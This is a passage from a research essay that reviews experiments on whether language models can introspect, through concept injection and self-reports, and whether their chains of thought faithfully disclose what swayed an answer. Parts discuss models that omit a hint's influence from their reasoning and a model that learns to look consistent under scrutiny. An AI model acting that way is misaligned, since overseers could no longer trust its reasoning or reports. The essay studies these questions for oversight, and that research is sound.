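To inject a concept, researchers first need its activation pattern. Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by each of 50 random words. For each word, he recorded the activations at the last token before the reply, then subtracted the average activations for other words. This roughly cancels out what the prompts have in common, such as being requests for information, and leaves a pattern for the word itself. For some other concepts, he used a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. For example, he got a pattern for "all caps" by subtracting the activations for an ordinary prompt from those for a prompt in capital letters.

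Next, the researchers choose a layer and add the pattern to its activations. If h is the list of numbers at one position in that layer and v is the concept's pattern, they replace h with h + αv, where α is the strength of the injection. In Opus 4.1, injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model's layers, with a strength of 2 or 4.

In the prompt, a researcher tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its "mind" and will do so on some trials but not others. The researcher then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before the line that announces the trial and continues while the model writes its reply.

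Lindsey had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge the replies. A reply succeeded only if it was coherent, claimed to detect an injected thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before it mentioned the concept. The last rule enforces internality, because the model has no written evidence of the concept until the concept appears in its reply. The "amphitheaters" reply breaks this rule. In another failed reply, with "ocean" injected, the model wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected the text, but the model did not report it.

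### How often Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded

At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 met all four conditions on about 20% of trials. In 100 control trials without an injection, none of the production models (the versions Anthropic released to users) claimed to detect one. Zero in 100 is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to about 3%, which is still far below 20%. A model with no information about the injection would also almost never guess the right word.

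The 20% success rate is the best Lindsey found after trying many layers and strengths. The model often missed weak injections. Strong ones took over the reply, and the model seemed to mistake the concept for something it could perceive. After a strong injection of "dust", for example, it reported a faint speck of dust. The successful replies also contain details that nobody can check. In one, the model described the injected thought as "overly intense", which may be accurate or may just be the kind of thing people write in such situations. Lindsey considers only the detection and the name of the concept verified.

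A model might report detecting an injected concept because injections make it more likely to say yes to anything. Lindsey tested this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no, and it did not say yes more often. The injection might also make the model more likely to talk about the injected concept, such as bread, and claiming to detect a thought would let it do so. Lindsey therefore changed the prompt to tell the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, so it could mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still detected injections in 18% of 50 trials.

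The ability depends heavily on telling the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of the 50 replies suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

Two other experiments tested whether models confuse their internal states with text. In one, Lindsey injected a concept such as bread while the model read an unrelated sentence. All the Claude models performed well above chance both at naming the concept when asked about their thoughts and at copying out the sentence when asked for it.

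In the other experiment, Lindsey wrote an out-of-place word such as "bread" into the transcript as if the model had said it, then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 usually called the word an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into the activations before that word, the model called it intentional. The visible transcript was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from the activations. This is good evidence that the model's report draws on something internal. It also shows that such a report can be mistaken, because the model had not chosen the word.

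Injection affected this judgement most at an earlier layer than the one that worked best for detecting injected thoughts. The model may therefore have several narrow abilities instead of one general ability to introspect. The essay *skepticism about introspection in llms* gives a reason to expect this. Different attention heads extract different information from earlier text, and training that makes some heads useful for one introspective task need not make others useful for a different one.

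### Noticing an injection and naming it

For the main result, Lindsey counts a reply as a success only if the model both notices the injection and names the concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, scored noticing and naming separately in two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They tested Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 others, each at several layers and strengths.

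| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, best layer | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False positives without injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |

The rates in the top row are higher than Claude's 20%, but they measure something easier. They include replies that named the wrong concept or none, and they leave out incoherent replies, which Lindsey counted as failures. The rates for correct naming are closer to what Lindsey measured but not equivalent, because Lederman and Mahowald averaged over several strengths. So the results don't show that Qwen introspects better than Claude.

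Lederman and Mahowald found no connection between the meanings of the models' wrong guesses and the injected concepts. A model with partial information about a concept should guess something close, such as "water" for "ocean", so this result counts against the idea that the gap between the rows only means that naming is harder than noticing. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names, 3,542 (about 75%) were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. "Apple" makes up about 0.003% of ordinary English text, but Qwen gives it a 97% probability when asked to "Name a word". Even with "apple" excluded, the wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

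This suggests that the models detect that something is unusual without detecting what it is, and then guess. When they guess right, it may be because the injection pushes them to write the concept's name anyway. If so, the claim "I detect an injected thought" could meet Lindsey's criteria while the next words, "about bread", are no more introspective than the "love" in his example. His rule about order allows this, because it requires only that the claim come before the name.

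Lederman and Mahowald tested the idea in three ways. They first put the concept's name into the conversation by changing the model's earlier reply from "Ok." to "Bread." At every layer in both models, this helped more with naming the concept than with noticing the injection. In Qwen, the largest gains were 17.7 percentage points for naming and 11.4 for noticing. When the word was visible but nothing had been injected, the models still never claimed to detect an injection.

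They then stopped the injection before the model began its reply. Qwen detected the injection about as often as before, but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Apparently the model had not yet identified the concept when it detected the injection, and needed the injection to continue in order to name it. They also counted how many words into the reply each guess appeared. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, whichever layer they injected into. Correct names took longer, up to about 43 words on average for one layer. This makes sense if "apple" is the default guess and the injected concept needs time to override it.

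The reverse can also happen, as in the "ocean" reply, where Claude mentioned the concept while denying that it had detected anything.

*Latent Introspection* (2026) reports evidence against a fully content-free mechanism. Under some prompts, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's replies and activations carried information about which concept the researchers had injected, even though the injection had ended before the reply. Lederman and Mahowald respond that an injection's effects can persist without the model recognising them. This is a fair point, but it makes their position hard to refute, because a lasting tendency to say "bread" and a recognition of bread would often produce the same words.

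Qwen's yes answers are not always evidence that it noticed an injection. At many layers, it was as likely to say yes when asked whether *another* model had received an injection, which it had no way of knowing, as when asked about itself. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on layers where this happened less. But at one such layer and strength, Qwen still said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers they chose, it said yes more often to the question about its own injection than to any of these others. This difference is their evidence for introspection, and 53.9% overstates the effect. Lindsey's control questions would probably not have revealed this problem, because they were unrelated to injection and the extra yes answers seem to depend on how the question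 is framed.

### The case against introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that success on a test counts as introspection only if the test requires two things. The first is privileged access, meaning that nobody could get the answers from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the model uses representations about its other representations. Using activations can't be enough, because every computation in a language model uses them. For example, a model that classifies a film review as negative uses its internal representation of the review's tone, but this wouldn't count as introspection.

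They first examined a test that seems to require a model to read its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues, who designed the test, pick a direction in the model's activations and sort sentences into two groups by how the activations for each sentence line up with it. They show the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to label new ones. The labels depend on the model's own activations, so correct answers look like introspection.

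But the labels may also follow something obvious in the sentences. Many of the test sentences come in contrasting versions, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her", and one set of labels largely matched whether the speaker had done something wrong. A model could learn to sort sentences that way without access to its own activations. When Singh and colleagues shuffled the labels used to find the direction, so that it was unrelated to right and wrong, Llama 3.1 8B did little better than always guessing the more common group. The new direction still existed in the model's activations, so a model that could read them should have been able to learn it.

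Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict labels that Ji-An's team had derived in another way. These classifiers saw only the input, as the numbers the model assigns to words before its layers process them, yet they matched or beat the model. Classifiers also did at least as well as the models on a test by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a model estimates how strongly it holds a belief when the prompt contradicts what it knows, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. The classifiers saw just two words, such as "France" and "Rome", and nothing they saw indicated a contradiction. On one measure they were right 57% of the time, against 48% for Gemma 3 27B.

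These results show that the tests can't distinguish a model that reads its activations from one that doesn't, so success on them is not evidence of privileged access. The results don't prove that the models got their answers from the input.

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the privileged access condition, because the prompt is the same with and without the injection. They object that Lindsey compared injected trials only with normal ones. On every injected trial, someone had tampered with the model's activations and the model's state was also unusual, so a model that could detect only unusual states would have given the same answers.

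To separate the two, they added a "gaslight" condition, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This makes the model's state unusual without an injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on his version of the task, with few false positives and a fair number of correct detections, but they also frequently classified gaslight trials as injections. When the researchers added an answer option for manipulation through the prompt, neither model could reliably distinguish it from injection. Llama was near chance and tended to choose injection, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

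The first of these findings is less damaging than it looks. If a model has noticed a strange preoccupation with bread and can answer only "injected thought" or "nothing", then "injected thought" is arguably the better answer. The failure with three options is more serious, since the right answer was available. But *Latent Introspection* suggests that a manipulated prompt also changes the model's activations, so a model might have access to its state and be confused only about where it came from. People can likewise know they are in a bad mood without knowing whether lack of sleep or something they read caused it.

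Singh and colleagues agree that a model could monitor its states without knowing their source, and that it could tell tampering from prompting without any self-monitoring. The gaslight condition therefore tests the claim that models detect interventions on their activations, which is narrower than the claim their paper's title suggests. There is no good evidence that the models they tested do this.

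Whether those models introspect in some weaker sense depends on what detecting an anomaly involves. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a threshold. Its reports could be accurate, grounded and internal, but the rule doesn't represent anything about itself. Lindsey hoped that his yes-or-no question would exclude such cases because answering it takes a step beyond having the thought, but the threshold rule also takes such a step. Researchers therefore can't establish from replies alone that a model meets the fourth criterion, and will need to understand the mechanism that produces the replies. Singh and colleagues think this is feasible because researchers can observe every internal computation in a language model, unlike in a human brain.

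### Smaller models that noticed nothing

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) tested eight models from seven families, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, and none could tell whether its computation had been altered. Ferrara took questions from existing benchmarks, altered a known part of the model's computation, and asked the model whether anything had changed. Ferrara then compared the answers with those from sham runs, which used the same questions but altered nothing.

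Without sham runs, a model that always says yes would appear to detect alterations perfectly. To avoid rewarding such a model, Ferrara used AUROC, the probability that a real alteration gets a higher detection score than a sham, counting ties as half. A perfect detector scores 1, and a model that always gives the same answer scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The models' overall score was about 0.5007.

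The test that produced this negative result appears sensitive enough to register introspection, since a model specially trained to report such alterations classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly under the same procedure. Simple classifiers could also find the information in the ordinary models' activations, although the models' answers did not reflect it.

The design includes two more controls. One applies random changes that disrupt the model about as much as the real ones, to test whether it detects only general damage. The other uses an observer that sees only the output text, to show how much an outsider could infer. Ferrara fully matched the random changes for only one model, but this hardly affects the main finding because the models already failed the sham-run control.

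Ferrara's result means that a model's fluent answers to questions about its internal workings are no evidence that it can detect changes in them. The result doesn't contradict Lederman and Mahowald's, because their models were at least 15 times larger and the two studies altered different things and asked about them in different ways.

### The untested frontier models

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of work on concept injection. He reran existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the evidence could be explained without introspection. He also examined how the results relate to models' tendency to deny having mental states, which could both hide an introspective ability and make it hard to measure. He calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens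 the case for it.

Shiller's conclusion assumes that current training is unlikely to produce introspection, and that the burden of proof therefore falls on those who claim to have found it. *skepticism about introspection in llms* argues for this assumption. Models first learn to predict text written by people and other systems, and understanding people helps with this more than understanding oneself. Later training rewards helpful replies and correct solutions, and a model can usually judge whether a line of reasoning is going badly by rereading it. The argument is weaker for anomaly detection because, as the essay accepts, noticing odd combinations of concepts could help a model direct its later processing. But the essay argues that getting from detecting something odd to representing it as a fact about oneself takes several more steps.

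The main reply to the sceptics is that they have not tested the models with the strongest results. Concept injection requires access to a model's activations, and only Anthropic has that for Claude. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this prevented them from repeating Lindsey's experiment on his model. Opus 4.1 might pass controls that Llama and Qwen fail, and newer frontier models might do even better.

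That is possible, but the existing results give little reason to assume it. Singh and colleagues point out that if Lindsey's kind of evidence were enough, Llama 3.1 70B would count as substantially more introspective than Claude. Llama then failed when given three options, so success on the original task can't show that Claude would pass the three-option version. Shiller accepts that outsiders can't reach a definitive conclusion about the best candidates, and argues that the researchers with access now have to show that their models are different. Anthropic could start by adding the gaslight condition to Lindsey's experiment, which takes a few extra sentences in the prompt and one more answer option.

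## The argument that both are one problem of grounding

The hint test and concept injection have such similar designs that researchers may be looking for one property in two kinds of text. The argument for that view goes roughly as follows:

1. A chain of thought and a self-report both purport to describe the computation behind an output.
2. A reader can trust such a description only if it is grounded, meaning that the computation causes the description, and changing the computation would change the description.
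3. So chains of thought and self-reports have the same condition for success.
4. If two kinds of text have the same condition for success, then getting them to meet it is one problem.

The third step needs more support, because grounding could be necessary for both kinds of text without being sufficient for either. Lindsey's definition of introspection has three other criteria, and one of them, internality, excludes reports that a model bases on its own earlier text. A chain of thought, by contrast, is useful because the model reads its own earlier text. A defender of the argument can reply that grounding is still the core requirement they share, and that it matters most to someone deciding whether to believe what a model has written.

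### Whether both are descriptions

The argument covers only self-reports in which a model explains the computation behind one of its outputs, such as Haiku's account of how it added 36 and 59.

The first premise is more doubtful for chains of thought. A step such as "5 + 12 + 13 = 30" is about a triangle and doesn't mention the model. One objection to the whole argument is that a chain of thought is not a description. But people who monitor models read chains of thought as descriptions, and researchers often classify them that way. The textbook by van Duijn and colleagues discusses reasoning traces under the heading of introspection, as possible self-reports about inner states. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), which studies chains of thought written when the prompt conflicts with what a model has learned, calls the property it tests "introspective faithfulness".

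Researchers can also look for a hint's influence either by searching the model's chain of thought for the hint or by asking the model directly. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) took the second approach in *Introspective Coupling*, training a model to say how its answer would change without the hint. Both methods concern whether the hint made a difference, so the first premise is reasonable, at least for hints. A chain of thought may do other things too, but it can include or omit the factor that decided the answer.

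### Agreement between words and behaviour

Pres, Li and colleagues give the strongest formal version of the argument in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (ICML, 2026). They point out that developers usually train and test a model on one output at a time, and that some faults show up only when several outputs are compared. They treat both introspection and chain-of-thought faithfulness as agreement between a model's behaviour and its descriptions of that behaviour.

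*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) illustrates the hint test with a prompt that asks what 3! (3 × 2 × 1) equals, offers the options (A) 3 and (B) 6, and adds that the suggested answer is A. The model answers A, but it answers B when the suggestion is removed.

Let *a* be the model's answer with the hint and *a′* its answer without the hint. Let *r* be a self-report about the effect of the hint, and *c* the chain of thought that the model wrote before answering *a*. Square brackets stand for 1 if the statement inside them is true and 0 if it is false. In simplified notation, the two consistency functions are:

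- Introspection: φ(*r*, *a*, *a′*) = [*r* explains the change from *a* to *a′*] − 1
- Chain of thought: φ(*c*, *a*, *a′*) = [*c* accounts for both *a* and *a′*] − 1

Both functions give 0 for a consistent description and −1 for an inconsistent one.

| What the model writes | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-report: "Without the suggestion, I would still answer A." | −1 |
| Self-report: "Without the suggestion, I would answer B." | 0 |
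| Chain of thought: "3! = 3, so the answer is A." | −1 |
| Chain of thought: "The prompt suggests A, so I will go with A." | 0 |

The chain of thought "3! = 3" scores −1 because it would support A just as well without the suggestion, so it can't explain why the model switched to B.

Applying the functions to a hint takes some interpretation. Pres and colleagues wrote the introspection function for changes inside the network, in which researchers copy activations from one run of the model into another, but it works the same way for a change to the prompt. For chains of thought, they say the second prompt should vary the factors described as decisive in the chain of thought. Taken literally, this would miss the most important case, a hint that never appears in the chain of thought. The table instead follows the hint test by Chen and colleagues, which Pres and colleagues cite as their model.

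The two functions have the same form, which supports the claim that faithfulness and introspection have the same condition for success. But this is weak evidence that they pose one problem, because Pres and colleagues fit many other goals into the same framework. A model is calibrated if its stated chance of being right matches how often it is right. A model is good at attacking itself if the prompts it predicts will make it break a rule actually do. Both are also forms of agreement between a model's descriptions and its behaviour, yet a well-calibrated model might be hopeless at finding its own weaknesses.

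Agreement also differs from grounding because it can be reached by changing either the description or the behaviour. Suppose a model says that it ignores hints, and its developers then train it until it does. The description now agrees with the behaviour, but only because the behaviour was changed to fit it. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) suggests this kind of training for cases in which a model's explanation describes how it ought to behave. That may be a good way to improve a model, but it doesn't make the model better at noticing what it is doing.

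### Why consistent outputs are not enough

Parcalabescu and Frank raised the main objection to agreement as a standard several years before Pres and colleagues proposed it. They argued that existing tests of faithfulness measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other. Consistency with the model's behaviour is necessary for an explanation to be faithful, but it is not sufficient. One part of a network could produce the answer and another the explanation, and the two could match because the model had learned both from the same kind of text.

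They add that a pass is always provisional, since someone may still ask a question that exposes a contradiction. They compare testing outputs to questioning a suspect for hours, and examining the network to using a lie detector.

Parcalabescu and Frank ran eight of the tests, along with a measure of their own, on 11 models to show how little the tests have in common. On a set of problems about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's explanations that counted as faithful ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 100% on the hint test and 0% on the test that cuts the reasoning short. It got both scores because it gave the same answer whatever the researchers did to the text. Since hints didn't change its answers, its explanations had no such change to disclose.

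Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns. If the suggestion "A" drives the answer but barely affects the explanation, the score is low. This is closer to a test of grounding, but two separate processes could still give weight to the same words. Parcalabescu and Frank accept this and classify their measure as another test of consistency.

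Pres and colleagues largely concede the point. They write that consistency between behaviour and explanation doesn't guarantee transparency or honesty, and that a model could be consistent because it had learned to look well-behaved under scrutiny. They reply that deception gets harder to keep up as the checks cover more situations. That is plausible, but it concerns how useful consistency would be to an overseer. It doesn't answer the objection, because a model can still score 0 on both functions without either text being grounded.

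### Causal bypassing

Grounding is a causal property, so the natural way to test for it is to change the computation and see whether the description changes too. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, explain why this can go wrong. In a hint test, researchers hope to find a single path from the hint to the words:

- the prompt contains a hint → the hint sways the answer → the model writes that the hint swayed it

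In a causal bypass, two separate paths start from the hint:

- the prompt contains a hint → the hint sways the answer
- the prompt contains a hint → the model writes that the hint swayed it

With a bypass, the model's statement is true and the researchers' change caused it, but the statement doesn't depend on what it describes. The model might have seen the hint and assumed that it mattered, as a reader of the prompt might. It would then have written the same thing even if something had blocked the hint's effect on its answer. Researchers could check for this by counting how often models claim that a hint swayed them when their answers show no sign of it.

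A bypass can also arise during training. Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to have a tendency, such as taking risks, then asked them about it. The models often described it correctly, but the researchers acknowledged that the training data might have taught the behaviour and the description separately.

Morris and Plunkett first thought that concept injection avoided the problem, at least when the model reports only that it received an injection. They added a correction after a commenter pointed out that an injected model might say yes only to get a chance to talk about the concept. Lindsey responded with the control in which Claude could choose its own concept, and the result makes this explanation less likely for Claude. The essay *Introspection or entropy?* tested whether injections also push open-weight models towards "yes" on unrelated factual questions, and concluded that these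 models don't meet its conditions for introspection.

Morris and Plunkett write mainly about introspection, but they include Chen and colleagues' hint test among their examples and say that the same problem affects tests of chain-of-thought faithfulness. This is good evidence that the two fields share a measurement problem, but weaker evidence that they study the same property, since different things can be hard to measure for the same reason. Placebo effects, for example, complicate trials of both painkillers and antidepressants, although pain and depression are different conditions.

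A bypass can only make a model look more faithful or introspective than it is, not less, because it produces correct statements that are not grounded. It can't explain why a model fails to mention a hint, so this criticism applies to high disclosure rates, such as those in Young's study, but not to the low rates that Chen and colleagues found.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows clear cases of bypassing in small models. In the main experiments, the researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B to report a particular neuron's activation at a particular word. After ordinary training on correct examples, the reports closely matched the neuron's real values on new text. But when the researchers replaced the neuron's value with a random one while the model was running, the reports for neurons in the later layers, except at the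 end of the text, matched the new values no better than chance. The model had apparently learned to estimate the neuron's usual value from other clues in the text.

The researchers then added random replacements to the training and rewarded the model for reporting the replaced value, which removed most of the bypassing. But the models did not report in ordinary sentences. For neurons, they gave a number through an extra output that the researchers had added, which Tang and colleagues accept could be called a probe. The experiment shows that accurate reports can be ungrounded, but it gives little evidence of how often that happens when a model talks about itself.

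### Whether trust requires grounding

According to the second premise, a reader can trust a description only if it is grounded. Stored self-knowledge is a counterexample. Morris and Plunkett imagine a person who knows from reading *Thinking, Fast and Slow* that people often judge an event likely because examples come easily to mind. The person correctly guesses that they have just done this, without having noticed anything about their own thinking. A model that has learned the fact "I am risk-seeking" could also be right without consulting its current state. A reader could reasonably believe the claim if the model's developers had checked it against thousands of the model's choices.

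Morris and Plunkett answer that stored knowledge can fail in unfamiliar situations, since training can't supply a fact about every context. Tang and colleagues' results fit this. They trained their models on English text, and the grounded reporters' advantage over the ordinary ones was small on English Wikipedia and larger on Bengali web pages. Grounding matters most where nobody has been able to check the reports in advance, which is often where an overseer most needs them.

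The second premise therefore suits chains of thought better than self-reports. A chain of thought concerns one particular problem, so a model can't have learned beforehand that a hint would sway its answer. Many self-reports, however, concern lasting traits, which a model could have learned about beforehand, so a developer could make these reports accurate without grounding them.

The premise may also be too strict, because it requires both that the computation cause the description and that changing the computation change the description. The two usually go together, but the first can hold without the second. Suppose two people throw stones at a window, and the first stone breaks it a moment before the second would have. The first stone caused the break, even though the window would have broken without it. Tang and colleagues point out that networks can behave like this, since other components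 sometimes compensate when researchers disable one. A neuron could then help cause a report even if changing the neuron would leave the report the same. For this reason, they think their own test may be too strict.

To be useful, a report should change when the computation changes and stay the same when only irrelevant things change. *Counterfactual Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) describes an experiment on three open models in which the intervention stayed fixed while the examples in the prompt varied. The mechanism the models reported changed with the examples.

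### Looking for a shared cause inside the model

If tests of outputs can't establish grounding, researchers can look for it inside the network. David Atkinson, Dillon Plunkett and David Bau did this in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*. They reasoned that if a model's behaviour and its report of that behaviour share an internal cause, the same parts of the network should matter for both.

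A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained to make choices for 100 fictional characters. For Gregor Samsa, for example, it chose between washing machines that differed in five attributes, such as noise and price. Each character had randomly generated weights for the attributes. During training, the model saw only pairs of options and the correct choice, not the weights. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines would not have helped the model guess them.

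The researchers used the model's choices to estimate how heavily it weighted each attribute. In separate conversations, where the model could not see those choices, they asked it to state its weights. They defined faithfulness as the correlation between the estimated and stated weights.

| | After 1,000 training steps | After 3,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the model's choices and the intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
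| Correlation between the model's choices and its self-reports | 0.25 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could accurately describe how it was choosing, and its descriptions became accurate without any training in self-report.

To compare models that could describe their choices with models that couldn't, the researchers trained the 1,000-step and 3,000-step versions on one new character at a time, using small sets of added weights called adapters. This gave them 32 matched pairs. Both models in each pair chose well, but only the one built on the 3,000-step version described its choices accurately. The researchers then estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to choosing and to reporting, and measured how similar the two patterns were. A score of 1 would mean that the same parts mattered in the same proportions, and 0 would mean that the patterns were unrelated.

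The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones, a difference of 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.36). The most important layer was the 38th for both tasks in the faithful models, but in the unfaithful ones it was the 38th for reporting and the 49th for choosing. The difference between layers in the unfaithful models resembles a possibility Parcalabescu and Frank had raised, that one part of a network produces the answer and another the explanation.

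These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the overlap directly. They kept only the parts of an adapter that mattered most for one task, switched off the rest, and gave the model the other task. The unfaithful models needed 8 to 12 times as many parts as the faithful ones to recover the same share of the adapter's effect.

This is the best evidence so far that researchers can measure grounding without reading the report. But the two groups' scores overlap, so researchers can't use them to tell whether a particular model is grounded. Every faithful model was also built on the later version and every unfaithful one on the earlier version, so some of the difference might come from the extra training and have nothing to do with self-report. Among characters built on the earlier version alone, similarity and faithfulness were only weakly correlated (0.197, with a confidence interval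 that barely excludes zero).

Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a faithful model with a low similarity score might be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are accurate but ungrounded. Such models could explain why the groups overlap, but so could an error in the method. The researchers can't yet tell the two explanations apart because they have no separate way to identify a correct confabulator.

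Guo and colleagues found similar evidence using hints. They took pairs of prompts with the same hint, where removing the hint would change the answer to one prompt but not the other. They copied activations from one prompt to the other, one position and layer at a time, and measured how much each copy shifted the model's answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.527 in a model trained on the same explanations without a method for keeping its behaviour stable.

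This result suggests that the model's answer and explanation come partly from the same mechanisms, but not that the model remembers what influenced its answer. The question about the hint included the whole original problem, so the model could have worked out afresh what it would answer with and without the hint. Guo and colleagues therefore claim only "behavioral introspection", not that the model has full access to its own computation.

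Some researchers have also started to study chain-of-thought faithfulness by looking inside models. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026) defines faithfulness as a relation between the information moving through a model's internal states and its gradual expression in the text. The method translates both the activations and the written steps into weights on the same list of words, so researchers can compare them layer by layer. The definition is close to the idea of grounding in the work on self-reports, but a match between the two sets of weights would still have to pass a causal test.

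### One condition, several mechanisms

Even if chains of thought and self-reports succeed under the same condition, the fourth premise doesn't follow. A thermometer and a fuel gauge both work only if the reading depends on the thing measured, but they use different mechanisms, so a broken thermometer is no reason to distrust a fuel gauge. Whether faithfulness and introspective accuracy are one problem in practice depends on whether the same mechanism grounds both, and none of the experiments above compares the two. Atkinson and colleagues compared reports with choices, and Guo and colleagues compared explanations with answers.

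There are reasons to expect the two kinds of grounding to have different mechanisms. A chain of thought can be grounded because the model reads each step and uses it in the next. A self-report about an unwritten process needs a route from that process to the words. On the stricter view of Singh and colleagues, it also needs a second-order process that represents that first-order process. They add that a first-order failure should produce a wrong answer, while a second-order failure can leave the answer right but the model's confidence in it wrong. If they are right, a model could follow its written reasoning perfectly and still have no capacity for introspection.

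The results from Tang and colleagues support the same conclusion. After learning to give grounded reports on some neurons, their models could not report on neurons or layers outside the training. The models also used overlapping but distinct sets of attention heads to report natural values and values the researchers had inserted. The models were small and the task was artificial, and a frontier model might have a more general ability. But if grounding doesn't carry over from one neuron to another, it would be rash to assume that it carries over from self-reports to chains of thought.

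Faithfulness and introspective accuracy can still become linked when a model reasons in writing before it reports. Comșa and Shanahan suggest in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* that a chain of thought could form part of the causal path from an internal state to a self-report. Atkinson and colleagues saw a possible example when they let their Qwen model reason before stating its weights. Its reports then stayed fairly accurate throughout training, even early on, when its reports without prior reasoning were poor. They ran this test only once and don't explain the improvement. The model may have worked through the choice in writing and inferred the weights from that. If so, the accuracy of its self-report would depend on whether the written reasoning matched how the model chooses without writing anything.

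## Writing reasoning out and reporting on it are different acts

A person who multiplies 24 by 36 on paper writes 144, writes 720 below it, and adds the two to get 864. If someone secretly changed the 144 to 154 before the addition, the person would probably get 874. The answer depends on the written numbers, and working it out from them takes knowledge of arithmetic but no self-knowledge. If asked afterward how they knew that six fours are 24, the person may say they remembered it from school. That report could be right or wrong, but it describes something that has already happened, so the answer stays 864 either way.

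The main argument against treating chain-of-thought faithfulness and introspective accuracy as one property is that the text plays a different causal role in each. When written reasoning produces an answer, the text causes the answer, whereas a grounded self-report is caused by the state it describes. A model could therefore follow its written steps exactly while having no information about itself. It could also describe one of its states correctly without the description affecting anything else it does.

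The argument works best for reliance, meaning how much the answer depends on the written reasoning. Disclosure is closer to self-report, because a chain of thought can mention what influenced an answer only if information about that influence reaches the text. Someone who uses "faithful" to mean only disclosure could accept the point about written sums and still think faithfulness and introspective accuracy are one problem.

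### Ericsson and Simon on verbal reports

For much of the twentieth century, many psychologists distrusted what people said about their own thinking. Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that these psychologists were treating very different kinds of report alike, and that some kinds were good evidence.

In Ericsson and Simon's theory, people can put into words only what they are attending to, which they hold in short-term memory, or what they can retrieve from long-term memory. Someone who multiplies 17 by 45 in their head will hold the 7, the carried 3, the 315 and the 765 in turn, and can say each of these aloud. Someone who adds 3 and 4 retrieves the 7 without any intermediate step entering short-term memory, so they can report only the answer. Long practice has a similar effect on other skills. Ericsson and Simon compare a practised skill to a compiled program,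 which runs faster but no longer makes its intermediate results available.

They distinguished three levels of verbalisation:

- At Level 1, people say something that is already in words, such as a number in a mental sum.
- At Level 2, they first translate a thought into words, such as the position of a tile in a sliding puzzle.
- At Level 3, they do some further thinking in order to speak, for example to pick out thoughts of a certain kind or to give reasons for what they did.

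Ericsson and Simon trusted Levels 1 and 2 more because talking at those levels leaves the course of thinking largely unchanged. In one experiment they cite, 40 people thought aloud while learning to tell patterns apart and 20 worked in silence. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, although the talkers took about 50% longer. Talking at Level 3 can change the thinking. In another experiment, some people solving the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, had to give a reason for every move. They found shorter solutions than the others and later did better on a harder version, so their reports didn't show how they would have solved the puzzle in silence.

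Thinking aloud also sounds different from explaining. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, describe a person thinking aloud while multiplying 24 × 36, who says things like "carry the 2", "fourteen" and "one forty four". Nobody would explain a multiplication to a listener that way. An explanation has to be coherent, so people tidy their thoughts and may switch to a more orderly method that is easier to describe. But in some experiments, thinking aloud has also changed people's accuracy, including at simple addition.

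Timing matters too, because memories fade and people fill the gaps by inference. Ericsson and Simon tell of a boy who learned to predict from patterns whether he would win on a wheel of fortune. When the experimenters asked him how the winning and losing patterns differed, he said he didn't know. When pressed, he gave a description that did not match the patterns. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000) found that reports made during a decision generally revealed more about its steps than reports made afterwards.

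Ericsson and Simon used these distinctions to answer Nisbett and Wilson's evidence that people misjudge the causes of their own behaviour. They replied that in many of those studies, researchers had asked for information that was never in the participants' memory. For example, researchers asked some participants how they would have reacted if the situation had been different. Participants couldn't remember a reaction they had never had, so they had to work out an answer.

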